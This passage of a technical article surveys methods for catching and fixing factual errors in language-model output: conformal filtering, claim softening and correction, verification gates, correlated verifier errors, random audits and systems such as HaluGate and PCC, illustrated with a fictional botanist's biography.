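Suppose nine labelled biographies have safe thresholds of 0, 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.85. For an 80% target, $k = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$, so the threshold is 0.60. For a 90% target, $k$ is 9 and the threshold is 0.85. For a 95% target, $k$ is 10, but there are only nine values, so the system would have to delete everything. A 95% target needs at least 19 labelled responses.

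The ten Molbech claims might have these scores:

| Claim | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

At a threshold of 0.60, the filter deletes the wrong date and three true claims, about Aarhus, the fourteen species and Molbech's death in Copenhagen. At 0.85, it leaves only the information that Molbech was a botanist who studied and taught at the University of Copenhagen.

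With an 80% target, the guarantee allows one filtered biography in five to contain false claims, and any number of them. The 80% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a developer with an unlucky set could fall below it. BalanceRAG's guarantee limits the chance of an unlucky set. The guarantee's main weakness is that an empty response counts as a success, because it contains no false claims.

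### Empty answers and broken guarantees

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how much text survives. Their system searched in up to three rounds, using the results of each round to write the next query, and then filtered the claims in its answer. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on two sets of questions:

| Questions | Target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers that were fully supported |
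|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80% | 65% | 45% | 70% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 32% | 20% | 74% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 10% | 4% | 72% |
| TriviaQA | 80% | 93% | 81% | 81% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 78% | 60% | 90% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 48% | 31% | 95% |

With a 95% target on Natural Questions, 96% of answers met the standard, but only because 90% of them were empty. Of the non-empty answers, 28% contained an unsupported claim.

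The experiment was small, with 30 questions for calibration and 30 for testing in each split. At a 95% target, $k = \lceil 31 \times 0.95 \rceil = 30$, so the threshold was the highest of the 30 values, and one bad answer could set it. The claim score was also crude, and a better one would keep more claims. It multiplied a passage's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim, and a passage that gives 1951 would be almost as similar to claim 7 as one that gives 1953.

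Better scores only partly solve the problem. Chen and colleagues tested many scorers on biographies, maths problems and search questions. On biographies, all of them kept few true claims at strict targets. They recommend reporting how many responses have any text left and whether that text is enough to answer the question.

The researchers also tested the filter on responses that differed from the labelled ones. When they calibrated it on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to text from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the share of fully true responses could fall below the target, especially in maths. With some scorers the share stayed above the target, but the filter deleted many more true claims. They also replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in biographies with plausible false ones, and the share of fully true responses dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration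 data restored the guarantee but left many more responses empty, and a developer would have to know roughly how many to add.

More computation didn't reliably help. DeBERTa, an entailment model with 184 million parameters, matched or beat language models asked to rate each claim, and within the Qwen3 family a scorer with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as one with 32 billion. Chen and colleagues report that DeBERTa uses more than 100 times less computation than gpt-oss-20b, but the estimates in their table give about 29 times. Either way, DeBERTa is the better choice when the system has a reliable reference text, as it did in these tests.

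One response to the lost claims is to vary the threshold, because a single threshold is too strict for some subjects and too loose for others. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) found that, at an 80% target, 86% of a Mistral model's filtered texts about inventions were fully true, compared with 73% of those about landmarks. They trained a small network to predict a safe threshold from the prompt and divided each claim's uncertainty score by that prediction. They then used separate data to calibrate one threshold for the rescaled scores. The overall guarantee holds even if the network predicts badly.

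The adaptive threshold made the guarantee fairer across subjects. It brought the figures to 81% for inventions and 79% for landmarks, and cut the average gap from the target across eight subjects from 3.6 points to 0.9. But the filter still deleted 82.0% of correct claims, compared with 82.2% before, because adapting the threshold can't recover true claims that the score fails to separate from false ones.

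### Claims that depend on each other

Deletion can also damage the claims that remain. A maths solution might state that a triangle has a right angle and then use Pythagoras' theorem to find its longest side. If the filter deletes the first step, the second has no justification, even if both are true. If the first step is false, deleting it may leave a wrong length with no visible cause.

Maxon Rubin-Toles and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the filter should use a graph of which claims depend on which. The simplest such rule deletes everything that depends on a deleted claim, which keeps the text coherent but makes it even shorter.

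The system in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) keeps or discards whole responses rather than editing them. It generates 20 complete responses and multiplies the confidence scores of each response's claims, where each score assumes that the earlier claims are true. If nine claims score 0.95 and the expedition date scores 0.3, the product is 0.19. A response whose date also scores 0.95 gets 0.60. The system discards responses below a calibrated threshold and picks at random from the rest, with abstention as one more option.

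Abstention starts with a weight of 0.1, and the 20 responses share the other 0.9 equally. If all 20 pass, the chance of abstaining is 10%. If two pass, their combined weight is 0.09, so the chance rises to $0.1/0.19$, or 53%. If none pass, the system always abstains. Calibration limits the chance that the chosen response contains a false claim, much as it does in conformal filtering.

Emmenegger and colleagues compared this sampling method with deletion using Llama 3.3 70B. In maths, deletion left very many solutions incomplete at targets of 60% and above. Sampling did better, and the solutions it returned were more likely to be complete as the target rose. The results for biographies were mixed. A GPT-5.4 judge found that sampled biographies lost less quality as the target rose when abstentions were excluded, but it preferred the filtered ones when abstentions were included. The sampled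 biographies that weren't abstentions were also slightly more likely to contain an error. Sampling works when the model sometimes produces a fully correct response, which is more likely for a maths problem than for a biography of someone the model has little information about. It also requires 20 full responses for every request.

### Making a claim less specific

If the system is confident about the decade, it can replace "in 1953" with "in the 1950s" rather than delete the date entirely. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) calls this *selective abstraction*. The paper gives the example of Google's chatbot Bard, which credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system, an error that preceded a fall of about $100 billion in Alphabet's market value in 2023. The claim would have been true without the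 words "very first".

Their system splits a response into claims and has the model state its confidence in each one. For every claim below a threshold, the model writes a series of vaguer versions and rates those too. For claim 7, the series might be:

| Version | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The expedition set out in 1953 | 0.40 |
| The expedition set out in the early 1950s | 0.75 |
| The expedition set out in the 1950s | 0.90 |
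| The expedition set out in the twentieth century | 0.99 |

With a threshold of 0.85, the system chooses "in the 1950s", the most specific version that passes. If no version passes, it deletes the claim. The model then combines the chosen versions into a new text.

To compare this with deletion, Goren and colleagues needed to measure how much information a claim carries. They count how many entities in Wikidata, a public database, fit the claim. If $|E|$ is the number of people in the database and $|E_c|$ the number who fit, the information is

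$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log |E_c|}{\log |E|}$$

Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" fits fewer people than "born in England", so it scores higher for information (0.39 against 0.28), while "is a person" fits everyone and scores zero. In this test, coverage is the share of the original information that the edited text keeps, and risk is the share of the edited text's claims that Wikipedia doesn't support.

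Goren and colleagues tested five models on 183 biography prompts and 76 prompts about other subjects. Selective abstraction had a smaller area under the risk–coverage curve than deletion in every case, which means fewer errors on average for the same amount of information. The reduction averaged 20.7% on biographies and 13.2% on the other subjects, and was largest for GPT-5.2's biographies, at 35.6%. Selective abstraction was only 7–8% better on average than having the model simply revise each doubtful claim, so much of the benefit seems to come from rewriting doubtful claims rather than from the ordered series of versions.

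The developer can calibrate the threshold for a target error rate among claims, and in repeated tests the observed rate stayed close to the target. A target error rate is a looser standard than that of conformal filtering, which requires every remaining claim in a response to be true.

Selective abstraction relies on the model's own confidence, so it leaves a false claim unchanged if the model is confident in it. A vaguer claim can also be wrong, as "in the 1950s" would be if the expedition had set out in 1949. Human and model judges generally preferred the edited responses to the originals, but "in the 1950s" would be of little use to a historian looking for the year.

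### Correcting a claim

Once the system has the archive passage, it can replace "1953" with "1951" and cite the source. The edit should change as few words as possible, because each additional change could introduce an error. When reliable sources disagree, softening the date or reporting both dates is safer than picking one.

Without evidence, a model has to correct errors from memory. Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, tested how much it helps to tell the model where the errors are. FactSelfCheck turns a response into facts with three parts, such as "Robert Smith, member of, The Cure", and scores each one by how many other responses to the same prompt fail to support it. The researchers then had GPT-4o correct biographies written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. It received no list of errors, a list of flagged sentences from an older detector called SelfCheckGPT,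 or a list of flagged facts from FactSelfCheck. These are the shares of sentences after correction:

| Guidance | Factual | Not factual | Model declined to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| Flagged sentences | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Flagged facts | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

The list of flagged facts raised the factual share by 35.5% in relative terms, compared with 10.6% for the list of flagged sentences. The lists came from different detectors, but the detectors were about equally good at finding wrong sentences, so the finer detail in the list of facts probably explains most of the difference. Nearly two-thirds of the sentences were still wrong.

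### Repairing and checking again

A repair loop sends rejected claims back to the model with the reasons for rejection, then checks the new version. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tested one on explanations of credit card recommendations. An optimisation program chose the cards, and a language model explained the choice in prose. The model also listed its claims in a fixed format, with the evidence, names and numbers behind each. Ordinary code checked that the cited evidence existed, that the names and numbers were on approved lists, and that the evidence was of the right type for the claim. The model had one chance to repair the claims that failed, and the system deleted any that still failed.

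| Model | Claims that passed, before and after repair | Verified claims per explanation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7% → 28.0% | 1.60 → 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% → 41.3% | 4.29 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% → 54.3% | 7.15 → 6.67 |

All three models made fewer claims after repair. Llama's total fell from about 10.7 claims per explanation to 8.7, so its pass rate rose slightly while users received fewer verified claims. Only GPT-4o-mini improved in both pass rate and number of verified claims, and the gain in verified claims was small enough to be due to chance. A second repair attempt with Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no clear difference.

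These pass rates don't measure whether claims are true. The code rejected "2400.0" when the approved number was "2400.00", and almost all the failures that remained after repair involved the wrong type of evidence. More seriously, the code can miss a wrong name or number in the prose, because it checks only those that the model lists.

Any edited text needs another check. After deleting or softening claims, many systems use a language model to join the remaining ones into fluent prose. Emmenegger and colleagues point out that this step can introduce new false claims. The conformal guarantee covers the list of remaining claims, not the paragraph written from it. Goren and colleagues found that rewriting preserved most of the selected content, but a small loss could still remove an important qualification.

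A correct edit can also make another claim false. Suppose the biography said that the expedition "set out in 1953, the year of the first ascent of Everest". Changing the date to 1951 fixes one error and creates another, because climbers first reached the summit in 1953. The system should therefore extract the claims from the edited text and compare them with the approved list. It needs new evidence only for new or changed claims, but it must also look for other sentences that depended on the old wording.

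### Showing readers the verdict

A warning leaves the original claim in place, so it works only if it helps readers judge the claim. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured something similar, whether an answer's explanation helps people or models judge if the answer is right. They sorted answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether a rater judged it correctly without the explanation. Their score averages a rater's accuracy over the four groups, so a rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5.

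For factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each claim in the explanation, and a small model rewrote the explanation with notes beside the flagged claims. The notes raised the score modestly for all three small models on both sets of questions, by 0.026 to 0.086 from starting points of 0.63 to 0.69. The raters were also language models, so the result doesn't show that people would benefit as much.

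The only human test in the study did not include such notes. Nineteen students judged answers to maths problems, and were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's explanation. The explanation apparently added little to what they could work out themselves. A note with the archive's date should be more useful to a reader of the Molbech biography, who cannot tell from the text that the date is wrong.

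Vague warnings such as "this date may be wrong" seem to help much less than specific evidence such as "a university archive gives June 1951". Zhu and colleagues took the answers a model was least confident in and reworded them to sound uncertain. The score usually rose by less than 0.02, and rewording every answer worked at least as well as rewording only the doubtful ones.

Labels that mark claims as safe can also mislead. Gupta warns that "verified" in VerityGate means only that a claim's listed details match the supplied evidence, and says products should explain this to users rather than present the label as a guarantee that the text is true.

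## Putting the checks together in one pipeline

A complete pipeline runs the cheap checks first and saves its searches for the claims most likely to be wrong. For a single request, the procedure is:

1. Decide whether the request calls for facts. A poem about moss needs no fact-check. A factual request may rest on a false premise, such as "Why did Grethe Molbech return her Nobel Prize?", and the system should look for one before answering.
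2. Generate the response, and keep any documents or tool results that the model used.
3. Compute a response-level risk score.
4. Accept, escalate or withhold the response. Low-risk responses go to the user, and most others go on to step 5. Withholding makes sense when a check could not help, for example because the system has no sources on the subject.
5. Extract the claims once, and link each to the words it came from.
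6. Order the claims by their own risk scores and by how much harm an error could do.
7. Retrieve evidence for each claim, starting at the top of the list, and label the claim supported, contradicted or undecided.
8. Correct, soften or delete the claims that failed, or add a warning.
9. Check the edited text again for new or changed claims.
10. Release the response if it passes. If it fails, try once more, ask a person, or decline to answer.

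*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) outlines a similar sequence and adds two useful rules. The first is that undecided claims never count as supported. The second is that harm and cost can affect what the system does about a claim, but never the verdict. Without the second rule, a system with a tight budget could start approving claims because they are expensive to check.

### Why the order matters

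*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline with many of these steps. Llama 3.1 8B answers from memory, and the system returns that answer if its claims score well enough. Otherwise the system searches trusted archives, then the open web if necessary, writes a new answer from the relevant results and checks its claims against them. If nothing passes, it returns an apology. On 586 questions, a judge model preferred the pipeline's answer 62% of the time and Llama's plain answer 11% of the time, and called the rest ties.

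About 14 of the pipeline's 65 losses involved false premises. When asked about Lionel Messi's second World Cup win, the pipeline found pages about his 2022 win and wrongly confirmed that he had won twice. Haque and colleagues recommend checking whether a question is answerable before retrieval, so the premise check belongs in step 1. In about 30 other losses, the plain answer was already good and the search added nothing.

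Claims are also easier to check before a model builds on them. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested a chain of four model roles that extract figures from company filings, calculate changes, write a report and review it. They altered 346 figures right after the first stage. In one example, a wrong cost figure for Boeing became "an 8.3% increase" and then a sentence about "significant cost headwinds". GPT-4o, working without the filings, detected 72% of the errors after the first stage but only 51% in the final report. A program that compared the figures with the source detected 92% after the first stage and 67% in the final report.

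Running the program after every stage left 16% of the errors in the final report, compared with 58% when it ran only at the end. That gap exaggerates the effect of timing, because the final check could flag errors but not correct them. The fall in detection is better evidence of that effect. A system that writes from notes should therefore verify the notes first. It still has to check the final text, because in a third of the cases the early checks caught, the next model removed the wrong figure without adding the right one.

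### What a gate saves and what it misses

Suppose a system produces 10,000 responses with 20 claims each, and 2% of the claims are wrong. That makes 200,000 claims and 4,000 errors. The gate escalates 30% of the responses, which contain 70% of the errors. The verifier then checks 60,000 claims, of which 2,800 are wrong. It catches 80% of the wrong claims and mistakenly flags 5% of the 57,200 correct ones.

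| | Gate first | Check everything | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 60,000 | 200,000 | 140,000 |
| Errors caught | 2,240 (56%) | 3,200 (80%) | 960 |
| False alarms | 2,860 | 9,800 | 6,940 |
| Precision of flags | 44% | 25% | 12% |
| Checks per error caught | 27 | 63 | 146 |

With the gate, the system catches 70% of the errors it would find by checking everything, with 30% of the work. Its flags are also more often right, because 4.7% of the claims in escalated responses are wrong, compared with 0.9% in accepted ones. However, 1,200 errors never reach the verifier, so even a perfect verifier could not raise the pipeline's recall above 70%. Any claims the extractor misses lower that limit further.

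Whether to skip the gate depends on the harm an error does. If $L$ is the cost of a missed error, $c$ the cost of a check and $f$ the cost of a false alarm, checking everything is worthwhile when

$$960L > 140{,}000c + 6{,}940f$$

At one cent per check and ten cents per false alarm, the threshold is about $2.18 per error. A wrong date in a botanist's biography may well do less harm than that, but a wrong drug dose could do far more. A system that handles both can send every medical response straight to the claim checks and use the gate for the rest.

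A developer should also compare the gate with choosing responses at random. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) made this comparison for single claims. Jev, a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text, judged 495 human-labelled claims against supplied evidence. When Jev was unsure, the system used the verdict of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra instead. This cost $2.92 per thousand claims, compared with $8.93 for using Astra on every claim, and accuracy averaged over true and false claims was about the same. But sending the same share of claims to Astra at random did just as well, so the saving came from using Astra less often, and Jev's probability added no measurable benefit.

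Jev alone cost about five cents per thousand claims. At those prices, judging all 200,000 claims in the invented case with Jev would cost about $10, while judging only the 60,000 escalated claims with Astra would cost about $536. A cheap verifier can therefore make the gate unnecessary when the evidence is already at hand. However, Jev approved 23% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14% for Astra. The dollar figures also exclude the cost of searching for evidence, and avoiding searches is often a better reason to have a gate than saving on judging.

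The invented 5% false-alarm rate is low compared with Do Rosario and Atef's figures, which imply that Jev rejected 18% of the supported claims and Astra 27%, although benchmark claims are probably harder than most. With a 20% rate, the gated pipeline would raise 11,440 false alarms, and only 16% of its flags would be right.

A second check on the flagged claims can remove many false alarms with little extra work, because few claims are flagged. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, used this approach to measure errors. A detector called Lynx flagged answers with a precision of only 0.36–0.57, and GPT-5 then separated the real errors from omissions and refusals. In the invented case, a second verifier would review 5,100 claims. If it kept 90% of the correct flags and removed 80% of the false ones, precision would rise from 44% to 78%, and recall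 would fall from 56% to 50%.

### Shared blind spots

The calculation assumes that the verifier would catch 80% of the errors in any response. If the gate and the verifier use the same model, they may miss the same errors, and then the verifier would do much worse on accepted responses than on escalated ones.

The gate leaves 1,200 errors in accepted responses. If the verifier's misses are independent of the gate's, the verifier would miss 20% of those errors, so 240 would get past both checks. In the worst case, all 800 errors that the verifier can't detect are among the 1,200. The verifier then catches every error in the responses it receives, and the pipeline's recall rises to 70%. But running the verifier on every response would find only 400 more errors instead of 960, and 800 would get past both checks. A team that tested the verifier only on escalated responses would measure 100% recall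 and see no sign of those 800 errors.

Results from Do Rosario and Atef show that two verifiers can make many of the same errors. Jev was wrong on 100 of the 495 claims and Astra on 107. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about $100 \times 107/495 \approx 22$ claims, but both were wrong on 66. They both approved 24 of the 198 unsupported claims, when independence predicts 6.5. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels, which would count against both models. Still, the two models come from different companies, so changing suppliers doesn't guarantee independent errors.

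Checking answers with a different model seems to work better than having a model check itself. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on questions about medical images. After allowing for how lenient each model was, its odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. Hiding the answer and having the model solve the problem again didn't fix this, because it repeated the same error 79% of the time. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on maths, logic and knowledge questions and found that checking helped most when the verifier came from a different model family and least when a model checked its own work.

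The evidence is mixed on how much independence a model from another company adds. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors, but so do more accurate models in general. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judge which of two answers is better and found that models from different providers were about as correlated as models from the same provider. In Rao and Callison-Burch's *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models that graded essays and chatbot replies repeated over 85% of the most confident errors of two cheaper models. If the errors were independent, they would have repeated about half. Passing the cheaper models' uncertain verdicts to a language model saved money, but the shared errors limited the accuracy gain to at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

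*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews of code, tutorials and scripts that contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the texts found 43% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 57%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from its being a different model.

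Giving the verifier evidence that the gate did not have is probably a better safeguard than using a different model. In Singh and Pawar's first stage, GPT-4o worked without documents and the program worked from the source figures. Both missed the same 2.3% of the errors, which is the overlap expected if their misses were independent. By the final report, the overlap was 24%, above the predicted 16%, because rewriting had made the same errors hard for either to detect. These results support giving the verifier new evidence, although the program already had the correct figures and a real verifier would have to find them.

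### Auditing accepted responses

A team can't use the pipeline's own verdicts to measure errors that escape both checks. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested a system in which a small Qwen model answered school maths problems and GPT-4o-mini decided which answers to accept. Repeatedly retraining the small model on corrections to its rejected answers made it worse. The error rate estimated from GPT-4o-mini's verdicts stayed near 3% throughout, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

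GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion, probably because better models make more convincing mistakes. A verifier that works well today may therefore miss more errors after the model it checks is upgraded. On harder problems, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 42% to about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which removed much of the saving from using a small model.

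The remedy is a random audit. The team draws accepted responses at random, whatever their risk scores, and has people check them against good sources without seeing the pipeline's verdicts. If a share $p$ of accepted responses contain an error, the chance of finding none in $n$ audited responses is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean audit leaves plausible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

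If the team audits 300 responses and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. In the invented case, up to 70 of the 7,000 accepted responses could still be flawed. If the team found three flawed responses in the 300, the upper limit would rise to about 2.6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the team would need to audit about 3,000 responses and find no errors.

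The hypothetical gate would fail such an audit badly. If its 1,200 missed errors were all in different responses, 17% of accepted responses would be flawed, and an audit of 300 would find about 51 flawed responses. If each flawed response had five errors, the audit would find about 10.

These limits assume that the auditors catch every error. If they overlook one flawed response in five, an audit that finds no errors in 300 responses supports a limit of about 1.25%. Auditing is also laborious because 300 responses contain 6,000 claims. The team must also audit a separate sample of the claims the verifier approved in escalated responses, and repeat both audits after changing the model, the gate or the sources.

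### HaluGate

HaluGate is a working system that covers part of this procedure. It comes from vLLM, an open-source project for running language models on servers, and vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes how it works:

1. A small classifier decides whether the request calls for facts. If not, the response passes through unchecked.
2. If the request is factual but there are no tool results to compare the response with, the system labels the response "unverified".
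3. Otherwise, a token detector marks words in the response that the tool results don't support, and joins neighbouring words into spans.
4. An entailment model compares each span with the tool results. The system discards the flag if the results support the span, and otherwise labels the span as contradicted or unverifiable.
5. The system passes the flagged spans to the application, adds a warning to the response, or blocks it.

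In vLLM's example, a tool returns the Eiffel Tower's construction dates (1887–1889) and height (330 metres), but the model writes 1950 and 500 metres. HaluGate flags both figures as contradictions.

The token detector has an F1 of only 59%. It misses nearly half of the errors, and about a third of its flags are wrong. The entailment filter can remove wrong flags, but it can't recover errors that the detector missed, so the whole system misses at least as many. vLLM doesn't report accuracy after the filter. It also trained a single model to find and classify errors at once, which reached an F1 of just 21.7%.

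HaluGate's strength is speed. A full check typically adds 76 milliseconds (162 at the 99th percentile, according to vLLM), while writing a response takes 5 to 30 seconds. Checks take longer with long documents. The detector alone takes about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens of source text and 365 for 16,000. The request classifier takes about 12 milliseconds and was 96.4% accurate in validation. vLLM reports that it improves efficiency by 72.2% in workloads where about 35% of requests are not factual, but skipping those requests would by itself save only about 35% of the detection work.

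The system doesn't search for evidence or repair errors. It checks faithfulness, so it would approve 1953 for Molbech's expedition if a tool had returned the old obituary. Its "unverified" label handles missing evidence sensibly, because it keeps an unchecked response from looking like one that passed. But by default the label appears in the response's technical headers, so users see it only if the application displays it.

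### PCC

HaluGate decides what to check based on the request, whereas PCC (probabilistic certainty and consistency) decides separately for each claim. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) compute two scores for a claim before any search.

The first score, certainty, comes from prompting a model to classify the claim as true or false. If $p_T$ and $p_F$ are the total probabilities of tokens that mean "true" and "false", certainty is $|p_T - p_F|$, or 1 if the two most likely tokens have the same meaning. For the second score, consistency, the model generates one set of explanations assuming the claim is true and another assuming it is false. An entailment model estimates how strongly the two sets contradict each other, and consistency is one minus the average contradiction score. If the model has reliably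 learned the relevant facts, both sets should contain the same facts. For the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, both should give Canberra as the capital.

Each claim then takes one of four routes:

| Certainty | Consistency | Route |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Give a verdict without searching |
| High | Low | Search for the point on which the explanations disagree |
| Low | High | Have the model name the missing information, then search for it |
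| Low | Low | Run a deeper search over several rounds |

Wang and colleagues compared PCC with SAFE and FIRE on scientific claims (SciFact), claims written by language models (FELM) and claims that take four linked facts to check (HoVer). These are the F1 scores for true and false claims with GPT-4o:

| Checker | SciFact, true / false | FELM, true / false | HoVer, true / false |
|---|---|---|---|
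| SAFE | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.44 / 0.68 |
| FIRE | 0.69 / 0.58 | 0.77 / 0.63 | 0.39 / 0.66 |
| PCC | 0.72 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.68 | 0.52 / 0.76 |

PCC was best throughout, though most of the gains were small and the SciFact and HoVer samples had fewer than 200 claims each. With other models, it usually beat FIRE. The largest gain was for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and weak model, whose F1 on false FELM claims rose from 0.23 with FIRE to 0.66 with PCC.

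Combining the two scores may not be necessary for calibration. PCC's combined score had a lower calibration error than the model's stated confidence in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, but consistency alone had an even lower error in nine of them. Keeping both scores is still useful because they help choose the kind of search. For claims with high certainty and low consistency, the targeted search did better than the deeper one on all three datasets, with an F1 of 0.67 against 0.55 on FELM. For claims with low certainty and high consistency, the targeted search did better on two of the three.

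The route without a search has the blind spot described above. If a model has firmly learned that Molbech sailed in 1953, both scores will probably be high, and PCC will approve the date without looking it up. The risk is greatest when the same model wrote the response, so a random audit should include claims checked without a search.

PCC also needs token probabilities and uses fixed thresholds, which may not suit other models or subjects. Wang and colleagues don't report how many claims took each route or how much computation the checks used, so it is unclear how much searching PCC avoids. Each claim requires several explanations and many comparisons between them, which could easily take more computation than one search.

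### Testing the whole pipeline

Good results for each component don't guarantee a good pipeline, because each stage changes the input to the next. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested a pipeline without a gate, from first answer to final text. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. A verifier, GPT-4.1-mini, checked the claims against European treatment guidelines, and the system rewrote the claims that the verifier rejected. The researchers ran the pipeline three times with each of four methods of searching the guidelines, then manually audited all 606 claims rejected on the first pass.

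Only 284 of the rejections (47%) were real errors, close to the 44% precision of the invented case. The verifier was wrong in another 235 cases. The remaining 87 claims matched a different source or another version of the guidelines. A team that counted every rejection as a real error would have reported about twice as many errors as the verifier actually found.

The verifier usually accepted the rewritten text, but the final answers still contained 76 claims that it rejected. Of these, 27 were correct and 49 were errors, including 17 that the rewriting had introduced. A pipeline that skipped the second check could not catch errors introduced by rewriting.

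Masimov and colleagues report that the pipeline cut real errors in final answers to 1.7%. That figure seems to count only errors that the verifier had rejected. A doctor also reviewed 100 approved claims without seeing the verdicts, and the researchers estimated from this review that 3.2% of approved claims were wrong (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%). The errors that the verifier missed may therefore outnumber the ones it found and failed to fix.

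A single run of the whole process caught 36–41% of the real errors, while three runs together caught 71–80%. Combining runs would also combine their false alarms, so a second check on the flags would become more important. Repeated runs were affordable, since the whole project cost $51.82, or less than three cents for each of its 1,920 runs.

An end-to-end error rate still doesn't show which component to improve. As Pavlíček and colleagues point out, if the verifier misreads a passage that settles the claim, another search uses more resources without correcting the error. The pipeline should therefore log the gate's score, the extracted claims, the retrieved passages, the verdicts and every edit. When an audit finds a wrong date in a released biography, the team can trace whether the gate accepted the response, the extractor missed the claim, the search missed the archive, the verifier misread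 it, or the repair step introduced the wrong date.
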